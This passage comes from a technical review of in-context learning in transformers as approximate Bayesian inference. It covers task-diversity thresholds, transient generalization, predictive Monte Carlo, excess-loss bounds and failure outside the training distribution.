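Raventós and colleagues call the network's behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because they compare it with the Bayes mixture under one particular prior, the distribution over training tasks. They are right by that standard, since the network had a higher training loss than this mixture, and more training did not make it memorize the tasks and close the gap.

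Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that the useful question is which assumptions make in-context learning Bayesian. Ridge regression gives the exact posterior mean under a normal prior, so a network whose predictions match ridge regression is Bayesian under that prior.

The experimenters chose this prior before training and drew the tasks from it, rather than fitting it to the network's behaviour afterwards. Changing the prior changed the network's predictions. When Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, the network above the threshold learned the optimal predictor for Laplace tasks instead of defaulting to ridge regression.

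We still need to explain how a network trained on a finite list of tasks learns the distribution the tasks were drawn from. With 32,768 tasks, the main network saw about 3,900 sequences from each. An ideal statistician with that much data could probably discover that the tasks repeat, and would then use the list. To keep using the normal prior, the statistician would need a strong initial bias against long lists. Two explanations of the threshold propose that training has such a bias, and both draw on how the networks change during training.

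### Generalization that fades

Panwar and colleagues noticed in 2024 that some regression networks become good at new tasks and then get worse at them. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied this pattern in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They trained two-layer transformers on lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks, and one more on a new task for every sequence. Each longer list included the shorter ones, so the researchers could compare every network on a task that all of them had seen.

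At the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 tasks approximated the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 362 or more approximated ridge regression. Networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks were in between. For networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression during training and then rose to that of the memorizing predictor, while the training loss kept improving. This pattern, in which a network learns a general method and later loses it, is called transient generalization.

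Carroll and colleagues also looked for the pattern without assuming which predictors to expect. They recorded every network's outputs on the same 512 sequences throughout training and extracted the main directions in which these outputs varied. The second direction corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and the memorizing predictor. Networks trained on few tasks went straight to the memorizing predictor along this direction, while those trained on more tasks took an increasingly long detour past ridge regression. However, the first two directions explained only 27.5% of the variation.

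To explain the detour, they borrow a result from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks. Suppose a Bayesian had a posterior over the network's own weights after $n$ training sequences. The posterior would favour the region of weights with the lowest value of

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss in that region and $\lambda$ is a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient. It works roughly like a count of the parameters that the solution needs. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple solution can win early and a more accurate one later. To take invented numbers, suppose ridge regression's loss is higher by 0.01 and its complexity is lower by 20. The preference then switches after about 20,000 sequences. If the loss difference is only 0.001, it takes about 250,000.

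Longer lists should make memorizing more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, and both changes delay the switch. Carroll and colleagues confirmed that the loss difference shrinks. They estimated complexity by measuring how much the loss rises when the network's weights move slightly. The estimate for memorizing networks increased with the number of tasks and overtook the estimate for ridge regression at about where the detours began. Above 32 tasks it unexpectedly stopped rising, which may mean that these networks only partly implemented the memorizing predictor.

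The theory concerns Bayesian inference over weights, whereas the networks were trained by gradient descent, so the argument is an analogy. The theory also predicts that networks should eventually stop approximating ridge regression however many training tasks there are, but those trained on more tasks than the threshold never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the cause could be limited capacity, insufficient training, a loss of flexibility late in training, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, but they reach no conclusion.

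Wurgaft and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Park and colleagues that trained transformers on a finite set of Markov chains and identified four competing algorithms. Each algorithm either retrieves a chain from the training set or infers one from the context, and uses the frequencies of either single tokens or transitions between tokens. After ABACA, for example, an algorithm that infers transitions gives another A probability 1/5, as before, while one that infers only token frequencies gives it 1/2. A network that ignores transitions is close to neither the memorizing nor the generalizing predictor, because ignoring them is not optimal under either prior.

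### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues turned the trade-off into a formula that predicts a network's outputs. They used three kinds of task: linear regression, classification, and an extension of the coin game in which urns contain several types of ball. In all three, after a short initial phase, the networks' behaviour lay close to the memorizing predictor, close to the generalizing one, or somewhere between them. They therefore modelled the network's forecast as a weighted average,

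$$q = p\;q_{\text{mem}} + (1-p)\;q_{\text{gen}}, \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training data. The exponent $1-\alpha$ is less than one because networks learn less from each additional batch than an ideal learner would. The last term, $\Delta K = \ln 2\,(K_{\text{mem}}^\beta - K_{\text{gen}}^\beta)$, penalizes the memorizing predictor's extra complexity.

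For $K$, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a short program, compressed the program together with any data it needs, and took the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor has to include its list of tasks, so its file grows with the list. Early in training the penalty dominates and $p$ is near zero. As $N$ grows, the loss term catches up, and the network switches from generalizing to memorizing at

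$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With more tasks, $\Delta K$ grows and $\Delta L$ shrinks, so the switch should come disproportionately later. If $\Delta L$ becomes small enough, the switch will not happen within any realistic amount of training, which would look like a threshold in the number of tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 combinations of task type, context length, number of dimensions and network width, with 11 training runs in each, and it fit very well. For regression, it explained on average 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. For urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97, and for classification the average agreement was 0.92. The team fitted the formula on 80% of the conditions in each combination, and it also did well on the remaining 20%. Wider networks needed a smaller $\beta$, which is consistent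 with Raventós and colleagues' finding that larger networks continue to memorize with longer lists.

The researchers fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the trained networks, separately for each combination, so the formula can't predict how a new architecture will behave before it is trained. It also doesn't apply to the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network. The complexity measure ignores which operations are easy for a transformer. In three classification conditions, it failed to explain why networks trained on few tasks memorized them, and the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five to improve the fit. Contrary to the formula, networks trained at a constant learning rate often didn't fully memorize their training tasks. Gradually lowering the rate helped, but in one regression setting it worked after 500 warm-up steps and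 failed after 5,000.

The formula's average of two Bayesian forecasts is also not, in general, the posterior predictive under any mixture of the two priors, because the weight $p$ depends on training but not on the context. A Bayesian who was unsure whether a sequence came from the list or from the wider distribution would update that uncertainty with every token, and would soon drop the list if the context fitted none of its tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, where this difference should matter least.

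Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, above which training brings the network ever closer to ridge regression. They found that the network can approach the memorizing predictor at the same time, and faster. Suppose the two predictors are 0.25 apart, and the network's distance falls from 0.10 to 0.08 for ridge regression and from 0.30 to 0.20 for the memorizing predictor. The network is now closer to both, but its relative position has shifted towards the memorizing predictor. They infer that with enough training the network would switch to memorizing. In the urn setting, they saw switches with 256 and 512 urns after extending training to 2 million and 10 million steps, although both came later than the formula predicted.

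For regression, the inference is still an extrapolation. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network four times as long, for 2 million steps, and its threshold did not move. Finite experiments cannot rule out a switch later in training, so it is safer to attribute the threshold to a particular network and training budget than to the regression task.

### Recovering the prior from the model's own continuations

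All these studies compare predictions, but Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues point out that two predictors can make the same prediction from different posteriors. In their example, a regression task has two weights, and the context holds one observation, $x = (1, 1)$ and $y = 1$, which shows only that the weights add up to about 1. Under a normal prior, the posterior spreads along the line of such pairs, centred on $(0.5, 0.5)$. Under a spike-and-slab prior, which favours weights of exactly zero, the posterior concentrates near $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but its mean is again $(0.5, 0.5)$.

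For the new input $(1, -1)$, the mean prediction is 0 under both posteriors. Under the normal prior, 0 is also the most likely output, but under the spike-and-slab prior the output is probably near 1 or −1. A network trained on squared error outputs only the mean, so comparing its prediction with the prediction under each prior would not show which prior it learned here.

Their alternative, predictive Monte Carlo, estimates the whole posterior by letting the model continue a sequence:

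1. Give the model a prompt, such as 32 coin tosses. To estimate the prior, give it no tosses at all.
2. Draw the next token at random from the model's forecast, append it, and repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Estimate the task from the completed sequence. For a coin, this is the fraction of heads.
4. Repeat the process many times from the same prompt, and treat the estimates as samples from the model's posterior.

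The method works for an exact Bayesian predictor because sampling a continuation from it is equivalent to drawing a coin from the posterior and tossing it repeatedly. In a long continuation, the fraction of heads settles at that coin's bias. After two heads, the two-coin prior and the uniform prior give nearly the same forecast for the next toss, but their long continuations differ. Under the two-coin prior, the fraction of heads settles near 0.8 in 94% of continuations and near 0.2 in the rest, while under the uniform prior it can settle anywhere from 0 to 1, most often at high values.

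Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues first tried the method on a transformer trained on coins with uniformly drawn biases. After a prompt of 5 heads and 27 tails, they sampled 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each. The biases estimated from these continuations closely followed the exact posterior, a Beta(6, 28) distribution with a mean of 0.18. Without a prompt, the estimates followed the uniform prior.

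They then trained networks on finite lists of urns, regression tasks and Markov chains. For regression, they replaced the single output with 256 bins and used log loss, because the method samples from a full distribution. For each continuation, they drew new random inputs and sampled the outputs from the network. The table shows which posterior the samples matched for networks trained on very few tasks.

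| Family | Training tasks | Prompt from a training task | Prompt from a new task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urns with 12 types of ball | 8 | memorizing | memorizing |
| Regression with 8 weights | 8 | memorizing | neither |
| Markov chains with 10 states | 4 | memorizing, less closely | memorizing, less closely |

Without a prompt, the samples matched the list of training tasks in all three families. As the researchers lengthened the list, the estimated posteriors moved from the memorizing posterior towards the generalizing one. At intermediate lengths (32 tasks for urns and regression, 8 for Markov chains), the estimates first approached the generalizing posterior during training, then moved back towards the memorizing one. The threshold and transient generalization therefore appear in the networks' posteriors as well as in their predictions. For urns, after 16 draws, the shift with task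 diversity was visible in the posterior but not in the next-token predictions, so the method can detect differences that a comparison of predictions misses.

The looser match for Markov chains has several possible causes. A chain with 10 states has 90 free probabilities to infer, compared with 11 for an urn, but the networks for the two tasks were about equally small. The reference posteriors also leave out the evidence in the first token, which matters when the prompt has only eight tokens.

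The regression prompts from new tasks are harder to interpret. The network's posterior may differ from both references, or the samples may not represent a posterior at all. The method's guarantee requires the network's distribution over sequences to be exchangeable, or to become so in the long run. A trained transformer only approximates an exchangeable distribution and might give slightly different forecasts after HHT and THH. If its forecasts keep drifting as it generates, the fraction of heads may not converge to a value that can be interpreted as the coin's bias. For Markov chains, the guarantee requires that the order of tokens matter only through the first token and the transition counts, and that every state keep recurring.

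Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues did not verify these conditions for their networks. When the samples match a posterior that they can compute independently, the match is good evidence that the method worked, but there is no such check when the samples match neither reference. Several weaker conditions would also suffice, including the martingale property that other researchers have tested in language models. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues report that diagnostics for one of the weakest conditions gave positive results on a small coin network but inconclusive results for TabPFN, where a reliable answer requires too many samples.

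## What limited capacity and imperfect training cost

The proof that training on log loss yields the Bayes mixture applies only to a network that reaches the exact minimum of that loss. Trained networks stop above the minimum, sometimes only slightly. Feder and Urbanke's network for the 0.2 and 0.8 coins had a total excess loss of about 0.002 bits over 256 predictions, while their two-layer network for the chain with nearly unrelated rows had an excess of 32 bits over 1,024 predictions. An excess does more harm in some contexts than in others, and the way to reduce it depends on its cause.

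### Where the excess loss comes from

The gap at a single context is the KL divergence from the mixture's forecast to the network's:

$$\Delta(x_{<t}) = D\bigl(\xi(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\big\|\,q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\bigr).$$

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* calls the difference between a trained predictor's output and the exact Bayesian posterior predictive in a given context the amortization gap. The predictor's excess loss is the sum of these gaps, each weighted by the probability of its context. The review attributes the gap to limited capacity, imperfect optimization and finite training data.

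To separate these causes, let $L$ be the expected loss and $\hat L$ the average loss on the training sequences. Let $q^*$ be the predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that some setting of the network's weights can produce, and $\hat q$ the trained network. Then

$$D(\xi\,\|\,\hat q) = \underbrace{L(q^*) - H(\xi)}_{\text{representation}} + \underbrace{\hat L(\hat q) - \hat L(q^*)}_{\text{optimization}} + \underbrace{\bigl[L(\hat q)-\hat L(\hat q)\bigr] - \bigl[L(q^*)-\hat L(q^*)\bigr]}_{\text{finite data}}.$$

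The representation error is zero exactly when realizability holds. The optimization error compares the trained network with $q^*$ on the training data, and the last term corrects for the difference between the training sample and the full distribution.

In the coin game, a memoryless network has a large representation error because it can only forecast 1/2. Its total log loss over 256 tosses is 256 bits, compared with about 186 for the mixture, and more training can't remove the excess of about 70 bits. Mikulik and colleagues studied this kind of error using feedforward agents with short windows. Where a gap remained even with a window as long as the episode, it must have come from the architecture or its training, because no information was missing.

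More capacity can also reduce optimization error. Mikulik and colleagues note that layers three units wide would in principle be enough for their prediction tasks, but they used 32 units because the smallest networks needed more training steps and converged less steadily.

### What a small excess loss guarantees

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what a total excess loss of at most $\eta$ bits implies for a predictor's regret, both on each task separately and on average over tasks. For one task, the regret splits into two parts:

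$$D(P_\tau\,\|\,q) = D(P_\tau\,\|\,\xi) + \sum_x P_\tau(x)\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The first part is the mixture's own regret. Averaging the second part over the prior replaces $P_\tau$ with $\xi$ and gives $D(\xi\,\|\,q)$. The network's average regret therefore exceeds the mixture's by exactly the excess loss, which is at most $\eta$ regardless of the number of tasks.

Li and Teng prove a similar result for squared error, the squared differences between the forecast and true probabilities, added up over the sequence. In a given context, the mixture's forecast is the posterior-weighted mean of the tasks' forecasts. The average squared distance from the tasks' forecasts to any other point is their variance plus the squared distance from the mean to that point. Replacing the mixture with the network thus adds at most $\eta\ln 2$, or about $0.69\eta$, to the average error. There is no such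 result for squared Hellinger distance, because the mixture doesn't minimize it. For example, if the prior gives probability 3/4 to a source of only 1s and 1/4 to a source of only 0s, the best first forecast of a 1 under that measure is 0.9, while the mixture's forecast is 0.75.

For a single task, the second part of the regret is an average over that task's sequences alone, and it can be far above or below $\eta$. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review, overlooks this when it writes the loss on one source as the sum of the source's entropy, the divergence from the source to the ideal mixture, and the divergence from the mixture to the network. That sum is correct on average over the prior, but for an individual source the last term can be much too small.

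How much too small depends on the task's prior weight $w$. Li and Teng prove that

$$D(P_\tau\,\|\,q) \;\le\; \frac{e}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac1w + \frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The constant is about 1.58. The exact mixture's regret is at most $\log_2(1/w)$, which grows slowly as tasks become rarer, while the new term $\eta/w$ doubles each time the weight $w$ halves.

The proof attaches a flag to every sequence. For sequences from the mixture, the flag is up if task $\tau$ produced the sequence, which happens with probability $w$. Given the sequence, the probability that the flag is up is the posterior probability of $\tau$. Now flag the network's own sequences by the same rule, and let $r$ be the probability that the flag is up. Using the same rule for both leaves the divergence between the two distributions unchanged, but it can now be split according to the flag:

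$$D(\xi\,\|\,q) = d(w\,\|\,r) + w\,D(P_\tau\,\|\,q_1) + (1-w)\,D(V\,\|\,q_0).$$

Here $d(w\,\|\,r)$ is the divergence between the flag probabilities $w$ and $r$, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the network's distributions over sequences with the flag up and down, and $V$ is the mixture of all the other tasks. No term is negative, so $D(P_\tau\,\|\,q_1)$ is at most $\eta/w$. The network gives each sequence at least $r$ times its probability under $q_1$, which adds at most $\log_2(1/r)$ to the regret. If $r$ is close to $w$, this is about the usual $\log_2(1/w)$. If $r$ is much smaller, $\log_2(1/r)$ is larger, but $d(w\,\|\,r)$ accounts for part of $\eta$ and leaves less for $D(P_\tau\,\|\,q_1)$. Working out this trade-off gives the constant.

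### Ten thousand coin flips for a hundredth of a bit

A better proof could not remove the $\eta/w$ term, because Li and Teng construct predictors that come close to the bound. Suppose there are $2^{20}$ equally likely tasks, and each outputs its own string of 20 bits and then zeros forever. The mixture gives probability 1/2 to each of the first 20 bits, which identify the task, and probability 1 to every zero after that. Its total loss is exactly 20 bits on any of these sequences.

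Suppose a predictor matches the mixture except after one of the strings, where it replaces the next $N$ forecasts with 1/2. Only one training sequence in $2^{20}$ begins with that string, and each changed forecast adds one bit of loss there, so the expected loss rises by $N/2^{20}$ bits. An excess loss of at most 0.01 bits allows $N$ to be as large as 10,485. On the affected task, the predictor's loss is then 10,505 bits, compared with 20 for the mixture. The upper bound for this weight is about 16,600 bits.

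The construction works for any deterministic task and any beginning of its sequence. If the mixture gives that beginning probability $p$, one can replace $\lfloor \eta/p \rfloor$ forecasts. The damage comes close to the bound when $p$ is close to $w$, meaning that the beginning almost identifies the task. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many such tasks exist for Solomonoff's mixture, which gives a task whose shortest program is $K$ bits long a weight of about $2^{-K}$. Each additional bit of program length doubles the possible damage.

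These predictors are built by hand, and the proof doesn't imply that gradient descent would find one. The average-case result also limits how widespread the damage can be. In the example, an excess of 0.01 bits allows 10,485 coin-flip forecasts on one task, or one on each of 10,485 tasks, 1% of the total. But ordinary testing would probably miss a flaw confined to one task. A test on 6,000 random sequences, as many as Grau-Moya and colleagues used, would have about a 0.6% chance of including the affected task.

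Li and Teng propose two changes to training that would limit such flaws. The first minimizes the excess loss of the worst category instead of the average. It requires category labels in the training data, but the network doesn't need them afterwards. The second works without labels and minimizes the average of the squared log loss, which penalizes rare large losses more heavily. This replaces the term $\eta/w$ in the bound with its square root, where $\eta$ now measures the excess in the new objective. The bound also gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, and the minimizer is no longer exactly the Bayes mixture. Li and Teng prove bounds for both methods but don't train networks with either method.

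### When the mix of tasks changes

Many tests use neither the whole training prior nor a single task, but some other mix of tasks. Suppose that no task is more than $C$ times as probable in the test as in training, and let $\xi'$ be the Bayes mixture for the test prior. Li and Teng show that the network's average regret in the test exceeds that of $\xi'$ by at most

$$\frac{e}{e-1}\bigl(\log_2 C + C\eta\bigr).$$

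The first term comes from learning the wrong prior, and even the exact training mixture can lose up to $\log_2 C$ bits this way. The second arises because a context can be up to $C$ times as frequent in testing as in training, so gaps there can count up to $C$ times as much. Setting $C = 1/w$ and testing on one task recovers the single-task bound.

If a family of tasks makes up a thousandth of the training data and all of the test data, the bound with $\eta = 0.01$ is 32 bits, about half from each term. If the family makes up only a millionth of the training data, the bound is about 15,900 bits, almost all from the approximation. The bound depends on the tasks' combined share of the training data, not on how many there are. Raising the first family's share to a twentieth would lower its bound to 7 bits, if the network reached the same excess loss on the new training mix. Li and Teng offer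 this as a reason to oversample important but rare kinds of data, or to generate more of them, and apply the same argument to fine-tuning that replays earlier data.

### Learning from a finite sample

The results so far take the excess loss as given. Li and Teng also bound it for a predictor trained on $m$ independent sequences. For any margin $\gamma > 0$, the probability that the excess loss exceeds the sum of the representation and optimization errors by more than $\gamma$ falls exponentially as $m$ grows.

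The *expected* excess loss can nevertheless be infinite for every $m$. Suppose a fair coin produces 0 or 1, and the learner chooses between two predictors. One gives 1 a probability of 0, and the other gives it a probability of 1/4. If all $m$ training tosses are 0, the learner chooses the first predictor, whose expected loss on a new toss is infinite. This happens with positive probability, $2^{-m}$, so the loss averaged over training sets is also infinite. Squared error avoids this problem because it cannot exceed 2 per step. Li and Teng bound the expected squared error by the representation and optimization errors plus a term that shrinks exponentially with $m$.

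The proof gives no useful estimate of how much data a real network needs. The rate of the exponential decrease is proportional to the square of the probability of the least likely sequence. For 256 tosses of the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, that probability is about $10^{-102}$, so the guarantee would only start to help after more than $10^{200}$ training sequences. Feder and Urbanke trained their coin network on 1.28 million sequences. The proof covers any set of predictors and does not use the regularities that let a network apply what it learned in one context to another.

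### Measuring the gap when structure is hidden

Feder and Urbanke's hidden codes show how the gap changes with network size and training. Each sequence uses a new code, in which each of 16 labels stands for a pair of hidden values, one with two possibilities and one with eight.

There are 259,459,200 possible codes, so not knowing the code can add at most $\log_2 259{,}459{,}200 = 27.95$ bits to the exact predictor's total loss. Over 1,024 predictions, it adds 27.5 bits. By the end of the sequence, the exact predictor has almost completely identified the code. Its regret on the next token is 0.0378 bits, compared with 0.0373 for a predictor told the code. The table shows the transformers' results, with two training runs for each entry.

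| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret after 1,024 tokens | Total excess loss, 1,024 predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact Bayes | – | 0.038 bits | 0 |
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143, 0.134 bits | 108, 105 bits |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128, 0.120 bits | 100, 99 bits |
| 4 layers | 6.4 million | 0.109, 0.075 bits | 94, 56 bits |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107, 0.056 bits | 89, 37 bits |
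| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040, 0.040 bits | 10, 8 bits |

A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and estimates the transitions between the 16 labels separately has a regret of 0.124 bits at the same point. The two-layer networks did about as well, so they seem to have gained little or nothing from the hidden structure, which the eight-layer networks clearly used.

Feder and Urbanke interpret these numbers with a rule. If an architecture can represent the exact predictor, the gap should shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training sequences, and if it cannot, the gap should stop shrinking. In the first run, quadrupling the two-layer network's training reduced its gap after 1,024 tokens only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, which suggests that the network's capacity is the limit. Doubling the eight-layer network's training reduced its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits, slightly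 more than the rule predicts. But two measurements can't establish how fast the gap shrinks, and the learning rate was also falling, which may account for part of the improvement.

The four-layer networks show that a gap can stall because of training rather than limited capacity. After 25.6 million sequences, one run had a total excess loss of 37 bits and the other 89. Both runs used the same architecture, so its representation error can be at most about 37 bits, and at least 52 of the other run's 89 bits must come from training. More training hardly helped that run, perhaps because Feder and Urbanke continued it at the final, low learning rate, which makes large changes to the network unlikely. The two-layer networks received their extra training in the same way, so training could also account for some of their gap.

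The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of depth. The eight-layer networks are four times as wide as the two-layer ones, have 26 million parameters instead of half a million, and used a different learning-rate schedule.

The best of these networks is still too far from the mixture for Li and Teng's single-task bounds to be useful. With a total excess of 8.5 bits, the bound for a family that makes up a thousandth of the training data is about 13,500 bits. A forecaster who ignored the context and gave each of the 16 labels equal probability would lose only 4,096 bits. The networks may well predict rare sources far better than the bound guarantees, but a low average loss doesn't show this, so one has to test those sources directly.

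In the shared-base family, where one hidden ranking of 64 tokens influences every row of transition probabilities, the smaller networks did worst when all the rows were identical. In that case, the whole context is evidence about a single distribution, so a predictor gains the most from pooling that evidence. After 64 tokens, the two-layer networks' loss was about 0.22 bits per token above the exact predictor's. The gap was 0.040 and 0.029 bits for four-layer networks with the same amount of training, and 0.007 and 0.003 bits for eight-layer networks with four times as much training.

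Quadrupling the four-layer networks' training barely changed their gap after 1,024 tokens from these sources. The gap stayed near 0.009 bits in one run and 0.008 in the other, while the eight-layer networks reached 0.004 and 0.002. Since both four-layer runs stalled at nearly the same level, a capacity limit is more plausible here than for the hidden codes.

### Regression estimators that change with size

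Earlier experiments on regression had suggested that larger networks come closer to the Bayesian answer. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) first asked how large a transformer has to be to run a known algorithm. For inputs with $d$ numbers, they constructed one that performs one step of gradient descent with a fixed number of layers and a width proportional to $d$.

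For ridge regression, the exact Bayesian estimator under a normal prior, the hard part is inverting the matrix $A = X^\top X + \sigma^2 I$. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse when a new example $x$ arrives, without starting again:

$$(A + xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

One such update takes a fixed number of layers and a width proportional to $d^2$, so in these constructions the exact method needs a much wider network than gradient descent does. Processing $n$ examples one after another takes $n$ times as many layers.

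Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers and widths from 16 to 1,024, on contexts of 40 examples. As depth and the noise in the data varied, the trained networks shifted from one textbook estimator to another, and the deepest and widest ones behaved like the Bayesian estimator. With $d = 8$ and no noise, a 16-layer network agreed closely with ordinary least squares, the limit of ridge regression as the noise goes to zero. Processing the 40 examples one at a time, with at least one layer for each, would take at least 40 layers, so this network must have used a more parallel method. The constructions therefore give a size that is sufficient for an algorithm but may be larger than necessary.

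### When the exact forecast is too expensive to compute

More layers and more training help only if some network of practical size can compute the forecast. A large number of tasks can make the mixture infeasible to compute while adding relatively little to its loss. For example, if a hidden code assigned 64 labels to pairs of values from 1 to 8, there would be about $4\times10^{79}$ distinct codes. Not knowing the code would add at most 264 bits to the mixture's loss, but summing over every code would be infeasible.

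Some averages over enormous numbers of arrangements can be computed exactly with a shortcut, such as the recursions behind PTW and CTW. A good approximation may need much less work than an exact sum. The eight-layer transformers ended within about 0.002 bits of the exact forecast for the 16 labels, although they have only a tenth as many parameters as there are codes.

Some priors probably have no practical approximation. Suppose each task is a 128-bit key, and its sequence is the stream of bits that a secure cipher generates from that key. The mixture loses at most 128 bits on the entire stream, because the first few hundred bits almost certainly determine the key and make the rest predictable. But a network that predicted the stream noticeably better than chance would have broken the cipher. If the cipher is secure, every network of practical size has a representation error of nearly a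 million bits on a million-bit stream, and more training data wouldn't reduce it.

Transformers are also limited by their number of layers, which fixes how many computations can follow one another before the network makes a forecast. A longer context gives attention more positions to read, which adds computation but no sequential steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) models one pass through the network as a circuit of limited depth, in which information can travel at most as many steps as there are layers. One pass may therefore have too few layers to compute a forecast that depends on a long chain of updates, each using the result of the last. The one-layer transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues studied had this problem on a small scale, and added up separate corrections instead of applying Bayes' rule recursively.

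A network can get around the limit of a single pass by writing intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each new token starts another pass that can read the results of earlier ones, so $T$ tokens allow $T$ passes in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* credits two groups in 2024 with showing that a transformer with enough intermediate tokens can solve problems that a single pass cannot. Such results rest on the widely held but unproved assumption that shallow circuits can't compute everything an efficient program can. The paper adds that when a chain raises accuracy above what one pass can reach, no shallow computation can write that chain, even approximately. The chain's tokens must build on one another, and the number of steps must grow with the input. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) studies how many intermediate tokens different tasks require.

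An exact Bayesian predictor would gain nothing from tokens it generated itself, because they carry no new evidence about the task. After one head in the two-coin game, the forecast of heads is 0.68. If the predictor samples another toss from its own forecast and treats it as real, the forecast becomes 0.765 with probability 0.68 and 0.5 with probability 0.32. The average is still 0.68, so the sampled toss only adds noise. If intermediate tokens improve a network's forecasts, they must do so by giving it more computation, so its forecast without them was not the exact posterior predictive.

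*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Language models were given a prior over several hypotheses and the outcome of an experiment, then asked for the posterior. Without intermediate reasoning, Gemma-4-31B-it identified the most probable hypothesis and gave almost no probability to the two that the outcome excluded, but it divided the remaining probability incorrectly. With reasoning, it recovered the exact posterior. In a harder setting without a simple formula, Gemini-2.5-Pro came close to the correct posterior by writing a program that estimated it by random sampling. These models computed a posterior from a prior stated in the prompt, which is a different task from predicting tokens under a prior learned in training.

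Repeated computation also helps networks trained specifically for inference. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, combined a transformer with a continuous normalizing flow, which gradually transforms random noise into a sample. On real datasets, the combined model's posterior samples were similar in quality to those from leading conventional methods, for models that include regression and hidden factors. The conventional methods are also approximate, so the comparison doesn't measure how far the samples are from the exact posterior.

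The extra steps use up some of the computation that amortization was supposed to save. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that Gemma kept checking its answer long after reaching the right one, using far more computation than the problem required. An agent that updates its beliefs after every experiment would repeat this extra computation with each update.

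## What happens outside the training distribution

Li and Teng's bound for a changed mix of tasks depends on the ratio of a task's probability in testing to its probability in training. This ratio is infinite for a task that training never used, so the bound guarantees nothing. The proof that log loss leads to the Bayes mixture has the same limit, because it determines the forecast only for contexts with positive probability in training.

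An unfamiliar test can differ from training in several ways, and an exact Bayesian predictor with the training prior would handle them differently:

- **The context is possible but rare.** The exact forecast is still optimal for the training prior. If a training task produced the sequence, the predictor's total regret is at most $\log_2(1/w)$. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* proves that, under its assumptions, the posterior concentrates on any true task with positive prior weight.
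- **The task is outside the prior.** Bayes' rule can move weight only among the training tasks. The weight usually settles on the task closest to the true process in KL divergence, and the predictor goes on losing that divergence on every token.
- **The context has a form that never occurred in training, such as a greater length.** Training does not constrain the forecast at all. An exact predictor can still continue if its tasks define what comes next, as a coin does after any number of tosses.

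These cases can overlap. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.4 is outside the two-coin prior, but any sequence it produces is possible under that prior.

### Rare contexts from familiar sources

Feder and Urbanke ran two tests on contexts where the average loss could hide errors. Both tests used the shared-base family, which has a hidden ranking of tokens.

In the test on tokens that had just appeared for the first time, the networks came close to the exact forecast. Tracking which tokens are common is not enough to do this. In the setting with the most uneven rows, a predictor based on token counts lost 0.211 bits more than the exact predictor after 64 tokens, while an eight-layer transformer lost only 0.012 bits more. In the family whose rows share no ranking, the transformer forecasts almost uniformly, and the count-based predictor lost 0.07 to 0.41 bits more than a uniform forecast.

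The other test concerned copying. When a token recurs, a predictor can raise the probability of whatever followed it last time. This helps if each token has its own typical successors, but if all the rows are identical, the order of the tokens carries no information. To measure how much a transformer gains from token order, the researchers trained two four-layer networks on the same sequences but shuffled the tokens in one network's training data, so that it could learn how often tokens occur but not which ones tend to follow which. The Bayesian counterpart was the difference in loss between the exact predictor and a similar one that treats tokens as independent draws.

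For sources with moderately uneven rows, modeling token order improved the exact predictor by 0.262 bits after 64 tokens and the transformer by 0.263 bits, with standard errors of about 0.03. When the rows were identical, modeling order made both predictors worse, as expected, but the effect was larger for the transformer. After 32 tokens, the exact predictor was worse by 0.031 bits, and the transformers in two runs were worse by 0.067 and 0.061 bits.

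### Failing as a misspecified Bayesian would

The 0.4 coin is an example of a true task missing from the prior. An exact predictor whose prior contains only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins soon assigns nearly all its posterior probability to the 0.2 coin. Its regret then stays at about 0.151 bits per toss, the KL divergence between the 0.4 and 0.2 coins, however many tosses follow. With the uniform prior, which includes 0.4, the regret falls to 0.003 bits per toss after 256 tosses.

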